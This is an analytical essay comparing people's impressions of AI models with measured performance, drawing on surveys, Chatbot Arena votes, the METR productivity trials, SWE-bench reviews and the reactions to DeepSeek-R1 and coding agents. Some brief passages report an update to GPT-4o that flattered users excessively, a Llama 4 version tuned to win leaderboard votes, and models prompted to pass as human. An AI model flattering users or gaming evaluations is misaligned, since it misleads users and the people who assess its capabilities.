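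Despite benchmark forecasts, some researchers were surprised by what the new models could do in practice. In a mid-2022 survey, AI researchers expected it to take years before a model could write a high-school history essay or answer easily searchable questions better than an expert. The blog Planned Obsolescence judges that ChatGPT and GPT-4 did both within months, though whether they answered such questions better than an expert is debatable. It also quotes Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, who told a US Senate committee in 2023 that he and many others were "surprised by the giant leap realized by systems like ChatGPT".

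Bengio's "giant leap" is hard to reconcile with Schulman's account of ChatGPT. But by the time of the hearing, "systems like ChatGPT" included GPT-4, and Planned Obsolescence mentions many researchers who were surprised by GPT-4's programming and reasoning even after using the free ChatGPT. These accounts are recollections gathered for a post arguing that experts underestimate progress, so surveys taken before and after the launch are better evidence.

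### How researchers changed their forecasts

The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in mid-2022 and again in the autumn of 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the second survey, which had 2,778 respondents, about four times as many as the first. Each respondent to the second survey had published at a leading AI conference or in a leading AI journal in the previous year.

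The survey asked about concrete tasks, such as folding laundry or building a payment website from scratch, and about two broader milestones. *High-level machine intelligence* means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Full automation of labour* means that machines could do the same for every occupation. Respondents estimated when each task or milestone would become feasible, whether or not anyone chose to do it.

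To combine the answers, the researchers fitted a curve to each person's estimates, showing the probability of success over time, and then averaged the curves. The dates below are the years in which the averaged curve reaches 50 per cent.

| Milestone | 2022 survey | 2023 survey | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 concrete tasks | | | 1.0 year earlier on average |
| High-level machine intelligence | 2060 | 2047 | 13 years earlier |
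| Full automation of labour | 2164 | 2116 | 48 years earlier |

Forecasts moved earlier for 21 of the 32 tasks and later for the other 11. ChatGPT may have changed researchers' general feeling about AI far more than their judgement of specific tasks. Someone asked about "every task" has little to go on except that general feeling, which an impressive conversation with ChatGPT might well change, whereas someone asked about folding laundry can think about robots.

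The contrast is much weaker than it looks, however, because forecasts of distant dates shift more easily than forecasts of near ones. In 2022, the average forecast was 38 years for high-level machine intelligence and 142 years for full automation, so shifts of 13 and 48 years are both about a third of the original time. Most of the tasks were forecast to be within about ten years, so the same proportional change would have moved them by two or three years at most. The one-year shift is smaller than that by a factor of two or three at most, not thirteen.

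The year by which respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a 10 per cent chance moved from 2029 to 2027, while the year for a 50 per cent chance moved by 13 years. Both dates came from the same question, and the nearer one moved about as much as the forecasts for tasks did.

A hypothetical case shows why this happens. If the average probability of full automation rises by a quarter of a percentage point a year around the 50 per cent mark, and respondents raise their probabilities by 12 points, the date at which the average reaches 50 per cent comes 48 years earlier. If the probability of some nearer task rises by 8 points a year, the same 12 points bring its date forward by a year and a half. The far-off dates also result partly from the method. Half the respondents gave probabilities for set years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, so for them a date in 2116 comes from extending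 the fitted curve well past the years they were asked about.

Near-term forecasts can also move only a few years earlier. AI Impacts kept tasks in the survey even if models could arguably do them already. If researchers in 2022 expected a task to be feasible in 2025, and a model did it in 2023, the forecast could move by only two years.

Comparing answers to the same question over time gives better evidence of a perceived jump. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved only one year earlier, from 2061 to 2060. It then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year. GPT-3 was released during the first six years, and the 2022 survey took place about when models were beating the forecasts on MATH and MMLU. Researchers may not have absorbed those results yet. But the large revision came only after a year of ChatGPT, GPT-4, competing chatbots and public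 letters about the dangers of AI, and the survey doesn't show how much each of these contributed.

Forecasts depend heavily on how the question is asked. The two broad milestones mean nearly the same thing, yet their forecast dates in the 2023 survey are about 70 years apart, and Grace and colleagues don't know why. Respondents who gave a year for each probability put high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, compared with 34 years for those who gave a probability for each year.

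This sensitivity to wording doesn't explain the change since 2022, because both surveys used both forms of the question and gave them equal weight. Even the more cautious group in 2023, at 34 years, expected high-level machine intelligence sooner than the combined 2022 forecast of 37. The second survey also drew on six conferences and journals instead of two, but the researchers found that this had no notable effect. Still, people whose answer can double with the form of the question probably don't have a firm date in mind, and a year of startling news could shift their answer without much new reasoning.

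### What the American public believed

*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports on the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, in which two nationally representative samples of Americans answered the same questions before and after ChatGPT's release. The first sample was 1,232 adults in November and December 2021, and the second was 1,169 other adults in April and May 2023. A further 1,099 people answered a supplementary survey in mid-2023.

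Most of the survey's questions are about whether AI has a mind and how people should treat it, so they measure belief in its abilities only indirectly. Between the two main waves, people became significantly more likely to attribute mental faculties to AI, to feel moral concern for it and to feel threatened by it. In 2023, one in five adults believed that some existing AI systems were sentient, meaning capable of good and bad experiences. Sixty-three per cent supported banning AI smarter than humans, and 69 per cent supported banning sentient AI.

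Other answers hardly changed. Support for giving legal rights to sentient AI was 37 per cent in 2021 and 38 per cent in 2023. In both years, the median forecast was that sentient AI would arrive in five years, although Anthis and colleagues found that expected dates had become earlier overall. The 2021 answers came a year before ChatGPT. Respondents had perhaps never used a language model and may have answered without much thought, but their answers suggest that the public did not have low expectations of AI even then. ChatGPT may have impressed people partly by letting them try something they had only heard about.

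The AIMS results can't show whether ChatGPT in particular changed opinion, because the two waves were about 17 months apart. In June 2022, between the waves, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine argued publicly that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. He lost his job over it, and his claim started a worldwide discussion. In March 2023, leading academics and executives signed a widely read letter calling for a six-month pause in advanced AI development. Lemoine may have changed as many minds as ChatGPT did about whether machines have feelings, even though hardly any of the respondents could have tried LaMDA.

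## How well users judge a model's ability

To learn whether people's impressions of a model are accurate, researchers have to record an impression and measure the same thing independently. User counts and opinion surveys don't do both. Most studies that do came after ChatGPT's launch, so they didn't test its first users, but they show how far impressions can differ from measurements.

### Blind votes between chatbots

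The largest record of such impressions comes from a website that opened in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena and is now called Arena. *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works. A visitor types any prompt, two anonymous models answer side by side, and the visitor votes for the better one or keeps chatting. The site reveals the models' names after the vote and counts only votes cast before the names appear.

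LMArena turns the votes into a rating, R, for each model, on a scale borrowed from chess. The formula, which the University at Buffalo's *CSE702, Spring 2024* (2024) explains for chess players, is

probability that A beats B = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Two models with equal ratings each win half the time, and a model with a 70-point lead wins about 60 votes in 100. A tie counts as half a win. The site first updated ratings after every vote, as chess federations do after games. In December 2023 it began calculating ratings from all the votes at once, because a model, unlike a chess player, isn't expected to improve between games.

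That month's ratings in *Chatbot Arena* (2023), from LMSYS, the research group that started the site, were 1153 for the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and 1112 for the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5-turbo. By the formula, GPT-4 would win only about 56 votes in 100 against GPT-3.5-turbo, although GPT-4 as launched had scored roughly 20 points higher on MMLU.

The table shows how easily one person could miss such gaps. It treats votes as independent and leaves out ties.

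| Rating lead | Votes won per 100 | Chance that the lower-rated model wins most of 5 votes | Votes needed for a 95% chance that the higher-rated model leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 (GPT-4 over GPT-3.5-turbo) | 56 | 39% | About 195 |
| 70 | 60 | 32% | About 65 |
| 200 | 76 | 9% | 9 |

Someone who tries five prompts on two models rated 70 points apart has nearly a one in three chance of preferring the lower-rated one overall. People who spend an evening with a new model can therefore reach opposite conclusions about it, even if they all judge it carefully.

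A narrow lead doesn't prove that voters are bad judges, because the models' answers to many prompts may be about equally good. If both models write a good birthday message, the vote depends on taste or chance. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that a category of expert-level prompts, which make up 5.5 per cent of the total, separates models more sharply.

A model's ability influences users' votes. Caoui, an economist at the University of Toronto, estimates in a draft study of demand for language models that improvements in model intelligence account for 61 per cent of the average user's welfare gain, and 71 per cent for coding. Many people's votes can also reveal an improvement that first reactions miss. For example, GPT-5 came first in every LMArena category, according to Interconnects' *GPT-5 and the arc of progress*, though many commentators were disappointed.

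### Length, layout and tone

Voters also respond to how an answer looks. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added four features to the formula that predicts each vote: the differences between the two answers in length and in number of headings, lists and bold phrases. It measured each difference relative to the two answers' total, so 20 extra words matter much more between two short answers than between two long ones. Fitting the formula to the votes estimates how much each feature helps an answer win and gives each model a new rating with that advantage removed.

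| Model | Rank from votes alone | Rank after adjusting for style |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |

The two "mini" models, smaller and cheaper versions of their makers' main models, fall sharply. One plausible reason is that a company can teach a small model the layout of a large model's answers more easily than the large model's knowledge.

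Length mattered far more than the other features, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists and less for headings and bold type. If LMSYS scaled the features by their standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer gains about 43 rating points, roughly GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5-turbo in December 2023.

This adjustment can't fully separate style from substance. An answer that explains its reasoning step by step is longer and may also be more accurate, so the adjustment could take away credit the model deserves. LMSYS acknowledges this problem and proposes randomized trials to address it.

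Tone also affects how users vote. Arena later had a language model classify the tone of the chatbots' responses. Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64 per cent of the time and negative ones 78 per cent of the time. Very negative responses also beat neutral ones, 54 per cent of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to make fun of them.

*Style Over Substance* (2025) gives more direct evidence from an experiment with deliberately flawed answers. Judges rated answers containing factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. When judges rated different qualities separately instead of giving one overall score, language models became better judges, particularly of accuracy, but crowd workers did not improve significantly. The workers may not have noticed the errors, because a false date is hard to spot in a fluent paragraph.

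### A model tuned to win votes

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone can download. A version of it had reached second place on LMArena, but Tech Edition (2025) reported that this was an "experimental chat version" that Meta had optimized for conversation and that developers could not get. The version Meta released ranked 32nd after LMArena added it, according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

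LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. The Decoder reported that the answers in them were longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena said in a statement, quoted by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and announced a change to its own rules. When LMArena adjusted its ratings for style, tone and emoji, the experimental version dropped.

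Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page ranks the model 15th of the 101 models that the composite index covered when Maverick was released.

A fall of 30 places can reflect a small difference in rating, because many models can be within a few points of one another. Among the 16 models that LMSYS listed in December 2023, third and fourteenth place were 49 points apart, which means the higher model would win about 57 votes in 100 against the lower one. The two versions of Maverick were also tuned differently, so some of the gap between them could reflect better answers and not just more appealing ones. Still, Meta reached second place with a version tuned for conversation, while developers who downloaded Maverick for other work got a version that voters liked much less.

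In the same month, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days because the model had begun to flatter people and agree with them excessively. OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. Ratings of single replies can't show whether a compliment that pleases someone at first would become irritating or harmful over a week of use.

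### A prompt that made the same model seem human

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) changed only each model's instructions, whereas the tuning in the Llama 4 case changed the model itself. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website for paid research participants. In each round, an interrogator messaged a person and an AI system at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person. The researchers analyzed 1,023 rounds.

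The researchers told all the language models to convince the interrogator that they were human. In some rounds, GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1 also had instructions to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. For comparison, the study included ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules, and GPT-4o without the character. The table shows how often interrogators picked the AI system as the human, where 50 per cent would mean they couldn't tell the difference.

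| System | Undergraduates | Prolific participants | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with the character | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| GPT-4.5 without it | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 with the character | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without it | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without the character | 17% | 25% | 21% |

A few paragraphs of instructions doubled the rate at which interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be human, so that they picked it more often than the real person. Without the instructions, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group, though it would score far higher on any benchmark of knowledge or reasoning.

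The interrogators' methods help to explain this. They made small talk in 61 per cent of rounds and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. They most often explained their verdicts by language style, such as a typo, or by how the conversation flowed. Some also picked a witness as human because it did not know something they thought any AI would know, so greater knowledge could count against a model.

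Jones and Bergen's results show that a model's manner can greatly change the impression it makes in five minutes. They don't show that the character made GPT-4.5 seem more intelligent, because Jones and Bergen asked who was human, not who was more capable. The character was the best of five prompts they had tried beforehand, so an ordinary change of wording would probably have a smaller effect.

### Developers who felt faster

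A vote or a short chat gives people little time to judge a model. Programmers who use AI for hours on their own work should be able to judge it better. METR tested this in a randomized trial between February and June 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025).

The 16 developers had worked for an average of five years on their projects, which averaged more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real jobs, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose whether to allow AI on each job. The developers completed 246 jobs, which took about two hours on average, and recorded their time. METR paid them $150 an hour. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, running Claude 3.5 or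 3.7 Sonnet.

| Source | Effect of allowing AI on time taken |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

The developers took about 119 minutes with AI to do a job that would have taken 100 minutes without it, but they believed it had taken about 80. The measured slowdown has a wide margin of error, from 2 to 39 per cent. Even if the true slowdown were only 2 per cent, the developers would have been badly wrong to believe that AI had saved them a fifth of their time.

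The measured result came from the developers' own time records for each job, which the researchers checked against screen recordings, so the developers' overall impression conflicted with their own records. They were fairly good at forecasting which jobs would take longer, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. But they misjudged the difference AI made, which nobody can observe directly, because a developer who fixes a bug with AI never sees how long the same fix would have taken without it.

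In the recordings, developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and a larger share prompting, waiting and checking output, which may explain where the time went. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions. Some said working with AI took less effort, so they may have mistaken ease for speed, but Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence on this.

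This doesn't mean that AI slowed programmers down in general, even in early 2025. These developers knew their projects very well, which left less for an assistant to add, and the projects had strict standards and many unwritten conventions. Fewer than half had used Cursor before, though those who had were slowed about as much. METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust conclusion than "AI slows down developers".

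### Why METR could not simply repeat the trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The results, in METR (2026), suggest a speed-up, though the range for each group includes no effect. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18 per cent less time (range from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more) and the new developers 4 per cent less (range from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more).

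METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate AI's benefit. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had withheld some tasks from the study for the same reason. One described avoiding any task that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 by hand, in case it was randomly assigned to be done without AI. Another completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay to 50 dollars an hour, which gave people less reason to accept the restriction. Developers who worked on something else while an AI agent ran found it hard to say how long either task had taken.

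*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside analysis, tried to correct for the missing jobs and developers. Under assumptions deliberately chosen to favour a large benefit, it estimated a 20 per cent speed-up, compared with about 6 per cent overall in the uncorrected data. METR judged that AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before. The slowdown found in 2025 therefore applies to particular people using tools that are now several generations old.

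The missing jobs make it harder to judge users' perceptions as well as their productivity. The people with the highest opinion of AI are the least willing to work without it, so a trial has the least data on the people whose opinion most needs checking. They may be right, but people in the 2025 trial who were just as sure that AI had sped them up were wrong.

METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimate of how much more valuable their work had become was lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question's wording. A respondent could honestly give both answers. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in an hour instead of a week, but the chart may add little to the project, and the researcher would never have built it without AI.

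METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the survey, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could look at published work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed responded, so enthusiasts may also be overrepresented.

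### When test scores overstate usefulness

Developers' impressions of AI in early 2025 were too favourable, and benchmark scores can be too. SWE-bench Verified, the best-known test of AI programming, consists of 500 real bug fixes from 12 Python projects, according to Epoch AI. A program marks each attempt by running tests on the repaired code. A project's maintainer would also consider whether the fix is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves everything else working.

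To compare the two standards, METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three of those projects to review 296 AI-written fixes, nearly all of which had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written the code. They also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted, and would have accepted only 68 per cent of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68 per cent, so a rate of 34 per cent would be adjusted to 50 per cent.

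Even after this generous adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI fixes that passed the tests. Models' scores fell by an average of 24 percentage points when the maintainers' decisions replaced the automatic marking. Some of the rejected fixes were badly written, and others broke something else or failed to solve the original problem.

Results for successive Anthropic models show how benchmark gains can differ from the progress a user sees. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus, the number of fixes that passed the tests rose from 51 to 60 out of 95, but the maintainers accepted hardly any more, because much of the newly passing code was poorly written. From Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the number rose only from 60 to 63, but the quality of the code improved. A maintainer could reasonably have been more impressed by the second change, despite its smaller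 gain in score. These comparisons are rough, though, because they rest on 95 problems and four reviewers.

METR does not conclude that the models could not write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally get comments and revise the work. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the complaints. The newest model in the review was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from 2025, so the share of acceptable fixes may well be higher now. METR also found weak evidence that scores were rising faster than maintainers' acceptance, by about 10 points a year, but the difference was smaller and not statistically significant when METR included only the leading model at each date.

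The review helps explain the 2025 trial. If a maintainer has to rewrite half of the fixes that pass, checking and repair take up much of the time saved. The saving is then smaller than people might expect from SWE-bench, where the best models of that time could fix 40 to 52 per cent of the problems by themselves.

### Studies that could have tested ChatGPT

Each of these methods could have answered part of the question about November 2022, if researchers had used it then.

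| Study in late 2022 | What it could have shown | What it would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Blind votes between ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 in one window | Whether people preferred ChatGPT's answers when the page and price were the same | Whether the preferred answers were correct, and the effect of the free page |
| Giving some people the free chat page and others free use of the Playground, with the same model behind both | How much the page itself mattered | The effect of the new tuning, and of publicity |
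| Timed tasks, with ChatGPT allowed at random | Whether it saved people time | Play, and tasks that people would attempt only with ChatGPT |
| Expert review of its answers | Whether they were good enough to use | What users could get by asking follow-up questions |

Blind votes would have been the easiest to collect, but Chatbot Arena opened five months after ChatGPT, too late for its first wave of users. Timed trials were also easier to run then than now, since few people depended on a chatbot and most would have agreed to work without one for an afternoon. For future trials, METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, or tasks chosen by the researchers instead of the participants. It could also assign each developer to work either always or never with AI. This would stop developers from withholding particular tasks, but would probably drive away even more of those who refuse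 to work without AI.

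## Later releases that felt larger than their benchmark gains

By 2025, researchers were testing new models as they came out, using blind votes, composite indexes and time-horizon tests, so later surprises are much better documented than ChatGPT's launch. Three of them drew a reaction far larger than their benchmark scores would suggest: the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, the image generator that OpenAI built into GPT-4o in March 2025, and the coding agents of the following winter, chiefly Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.5.

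| | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o images | Claude Code with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch index, against the best model already out | 3 points lower | Not measured | 3 points lower |
| What changed for users | Free app, downloadable model, visible reasoning | Better pictures in a chatbot they already had | A better and cheaper model in an existing tool |
| Reaction | Top of the US App Store, record one-day loss for Nvidia | A flood of pictures on social media | Programmers described their work differently, and software shares fell |

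### DeepSeek-R1 and the best model of its day

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company owned by a hedge fund, released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a *reasoning model*, which writes out a long chain of working before it answers. OpenAI had introduced this kind of model with an early version of o1 the previous September, and released the full version in December. DeepSeek's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), compares R1 with o1, using scores from OpenAI's reports because o1 was hard to access from mainland China. The comparison also includes GPT-4o, which ChatGPT offered to free users.

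| Benchmark | GPT-4o (May 2024) | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (school mathematics competition) | 9.3 | 79.2 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 32.9 | 63.4 | 65.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real bug fixes) | 38.8 | 48.9 | 49.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (doctoral-level science) | 49.9 | 75.7 | 71.5 |
| Aider Polyglot (code editing) | 16.0 | 61.7 | 53.3 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 38.2 | 47.0 | 30.1 |

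The paper reports scores for R1 and o1 on ten benchmarks, and each leads on five. But R1 never leads by more than 2.5 points, while o1 leads by 8 on Aider and 17 on SimpleQA. Epoch AI puts R1 at 139.7 on its composite index and o1 at 142.7, and their uncertainty ranges do not quite overlap. R1 did better on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on responses. Four days after its release, it shared first place with o1 and a Google model in the ranking adjusted for style.

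None of this was new to people who already paid for o1. For people using free chatbots, though, the best available model was now about 10 points higher on the index than the last 2024 version of GPT-4o. Leading models have gained about 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived, so free users got about nine months of progress in a day. ChatGPT's first users had been in a similar position.

### The app and the share price

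DeepSeek's app came out on 11 January, and by the time it entered the top ten in the US App Store it was getting about 300,000 downloads a day. Over the weekend of 25 January it overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app there. On the Monday, shares in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use, fell by 17 per cent. The fall cut the company's market value by $589 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap*. NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap* reports that this was the largest one-day loss for any US company, more than double the previous record of $279 billion. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", a phrase repeated in 404 Media's *DeepSeek Mania Shakes AI Industry to Its Core*.

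R1 had already been out for a week when investors reacted. The claim that alarmed them most, that DeepSeek had trained a strong model for less than $6 million, was about an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, and had been public since late December. Over that weekend, the number of people who had the app and were talking about it had grown, which suggests that investors were responding to the attention rather than to what the model could do.

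Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, explained the app's popularity that week in *DeepSeek Panic at the App Store*. The app was completely free and had no advertisements, and the model was good. It showed its reasoning, which people found interesting and which made them trust it more. It was also new, and the panic itself brought in more users. Mowshowitz was using R1 for much of his own work and called it by far the best open model. He also noted that a chart position means little, since another Chinese app, RedNote, had been at the top two weeks before.

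Offering a good free chatbot doesn't explain DeepSeek's downloads by itself. Anthropic's Claude also had a free app, but it ranked outside the top 200 and got about as many downloads in a month as DeepSeek's was getting in a day. The remaining explanations are DeepSeek's visible reasoning, its novelty and the news coverage, which all arrived together, so their effects can't be separated using download counts.

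Mowshowitz was harsher seven months later in a post titled *GPT-5*, where he described R1 as an ordinary good model, "substantially behind the frontier". He said several things had misled people at once. They had misread the cost, and the unfamiliar style made the model seem better than it was. DeepSeek had also skipped steps such as safety testing, which made its progress look faster, and the release came when it was easy to tell a story about Chinese momentum. Most of these explanations hold up, but "substantially" is too strong for a gap of 3 index points, which is about two and a half months of progress at 14 points a year.

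### Whether the cost was the real advance

The cost claim matters because a cheaper model of equal quality would be a real advance that benchmark scores could not show. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued that the cost was unremarkable. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he guesses that the cost of training a model of fixed quality falls about fourfold each year. He also thinks V3 was somewhat weaker than the American models it was compared with, which would account for roughly another twofold difference in training cost. Together, these estimates imply that a model costing an eighth as much to train as year-old American ones is in line with the existing trend. He says Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, not billions.

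The figure of under $6 million also covers only the final training run, not failed experiments, staff or the chips themselves. Nathan Lambert, a researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, put DeepSeek's yearly costs closer to $500 million.

Amodei runs a competitor and was arguing for tighter controls on chip exports to China, so he had reasons to make R1 look ordinary. But he also conceded two points against his interest, that V3 was a genuine innovation and that R1 got results similar to o1's. He argued that V3 deserved the attention more than R1 because it contained the clever engineering, yet the public had ignored it for a month.

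He attributes the attention to R1 being the first model to show users its chain of reasoning, whereas o1 showed only the answer. He calls this a user interface choice that has nothing to do with the model, but DeepSeek also changed the model's training to make its reasoning easier to read. It had first trained a version called R1-Zero by rewarding only correct answers and a required format. R1-Zero's score on AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training, but its reasoning was hard to read and switched between English and Chinese. For R1, the company added a reward for keeping to one language, although its own experiments showed that this made the model slightly worse. OpenAI made a similar trade-off when it tuned InstructGPT, giving up a little measured performance for output that suited people better.

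The opposing case rests more on what DeepSeek released than on the cost of training. Anyone could download R1's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and use or change them under the permissive MIT licence. DeepSeek also published its method, which OpenAI had not done for o1. The company's paper calls it "a huge milestone" that an open model could perform comparably with closed ones, especially at such a low price. Analysts in The Christian Science Monitor's *China's DeepSeek impresses. But is a 'fast follow' good enough in AI?* saw both a real achievement and hype. A commenter on a LessWrong copy of Amodei's essay quotes the team behind the ARC-AGI benchmark as saying R1-Zero mattered significantly more than R1, and asks whether Amodei had played it down.

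These two positions are compatible. R1 greatly changed who could use a model of the best models' standard, and on what terms, without advancing what the best models could do.

Later events support that split. DeepSeek fell further behind OpenAI. Its V4-Pro, released in April 2026 a day after GPT-5.5, scored 149.2 on Epoch's index to GPT-5.5's 158.7, widening the gap from 3 points to more than 9. But open-weight models as a group stayed close. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, reached 157.3 in July 2026, about 5 points below the record. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) describes the gap between open and closed models as nearly closed.

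The investors' fear that efficient models would reduce demand for chips held up less well. Amodei called the fall in Nvidia's shares "baffling", and analysts at Cantor told clients to buy because they expected cheaper AI to be used more. Nvidia reached a record value in October 2026. It then lost nearly $1.4 trillion by early November, more than twice the DeepSeek loss, as Puri (2026) reports in *Nvidia Has Lost Nearly $1.4 Trillion Since Its October Record*. A share price 21 months later depends on many things, but the October record makes a collapse in demand unlikely.

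### Pictures and text benchmarks

OpenAI added image generation to GPT-4o on 25 March 2025. ChatGPT had previously produced pictures by sending a written description to a separate model, DALL·E 3, but GPT-4o made them itself. It was much better at spelling words inside a picture, following a long list of instructions, and changing one part of a photograph while leaving the rest alone. Within days, social media was full of family photographs redrawn in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli.

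Epoch's table has no entry for this release. It lists three versions of GPT-4o from 2024, all scoring between 128.8 and 129.4, and there is no reason to think a fourth version would have scored differently. MMLU, GPQA and SWE-bench do not test image generation.

The improvement was therefore real, and anyone could check it by asking for a poster and reading the words on it. It could seem abrupt because one wrong letter can spoil a poster. Suppose a poster has 30 letters. If a model gets each letter right 95 per cent of the time, about one poster in five is usable, and at 99.5 per cent, about six in seven are. These rates are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any task with many steps where one mistake spoils the result.

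The change in access was smaller than for ChatGPT or R1. Hundreds of millions of people already used the chat page, and free users got the new feature within about a week, so it was easy to try. The results were also easier to share than a better answer to a chemistry question, because a friend can judge a picture at a glance.

ChatGPT's weekly users rose from 400 million to 700 million between February and July 2025. The pictures probably contributed, but OpenAI also released several new models in those months, and the two totals aren't enough to determine which of these releases brought people in.

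### What changed for programmers

A coding agent is a language model inside a program, called a *scaffold*, that lets it work on a software project by itself. The model reads files, changes them, runs the code, looks at the result and decides what to do next. Anthropic's scaffold is called Claude Code, and OpenAI's is called Codex.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025. It scored 150.0 on Epoch's index, 3 points more than Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored two months earlier and 3 points less than Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released the week before. Kaliaperumal lists its SWE-bench Verified score as 76.8 per cent, compared with 74.9 for GPT-5 in August and 72.5 for Claude Opus 4 in May. Anthropic charged developers a third of the previous Opus's price.

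The best-known description of what followed comes from Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI. In October 2025 he called the hype around coding agents exaggerated. In late January 2026 he wrote that agents had "crossed some kind of threshold of coherence around December 2025", and that this had caused a phase shift in software engineering. The blog post *AI Made Developers Slower Then December Happened* (2026) sets the two statements side by side. Karpathy's view carries some weight because he had been unimpressed two or three months earlier, though he is one person, and an unusual one. He named Codex as well as Claude, so he wasn't describing a single model.

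Use of agents was already growing before December. METR saw it rise among open-source developers throughout 2025, which is partly why its second productivity trial had trouble finding people willing to work without AI. As with ChatGPT, the sudden change may have been in what people believed and said.

Shares in software and data companies fell sharply in early February 2026, after Anthropic released add-ons that adapted its agent for office work such as reviewing contracts. Investors feared that customers would use agents for work they had been buying software to do. The fall is weak evidence of what agents could do, because a share price depends on guesses about how good agents will become, who will sell them and how fast customers will switch. The Nvidia episode a year earlier shows how much such guesses can differ from what a model can do.

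### Did the benchmark miss a real gain?

Programmers may have been right that Opus 4.5 and its rivals were far better than their predecessors, and SWE-bench Verified scores may have been too close to their ceiling to show the improvement.

The ceiling was further away than that suggests. Opus 4.5 still failed 23 per cent of the problems, and Claude Opus 5 scored 97 per cent in July 2026, so there were at least 20 points left to gain. Kaliaperumal also fits a trend to the odds of success, meaning the number of problems solved for each one failed, which allows for the way scores flatten near the top. The odds grew about 5.8-fold a year. Over the six months from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 that would be a factor of 2.4, but the actual factor was 1.3. Over the next eight months it was nearly 10, where the trend predicts 3.2. On this benchmark the winter's celebrated model was a disappointment, and the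 large gain came afterwards, from newer models. (Some of these scores come from the companies and others from independent testers, so the factors are approximate.)

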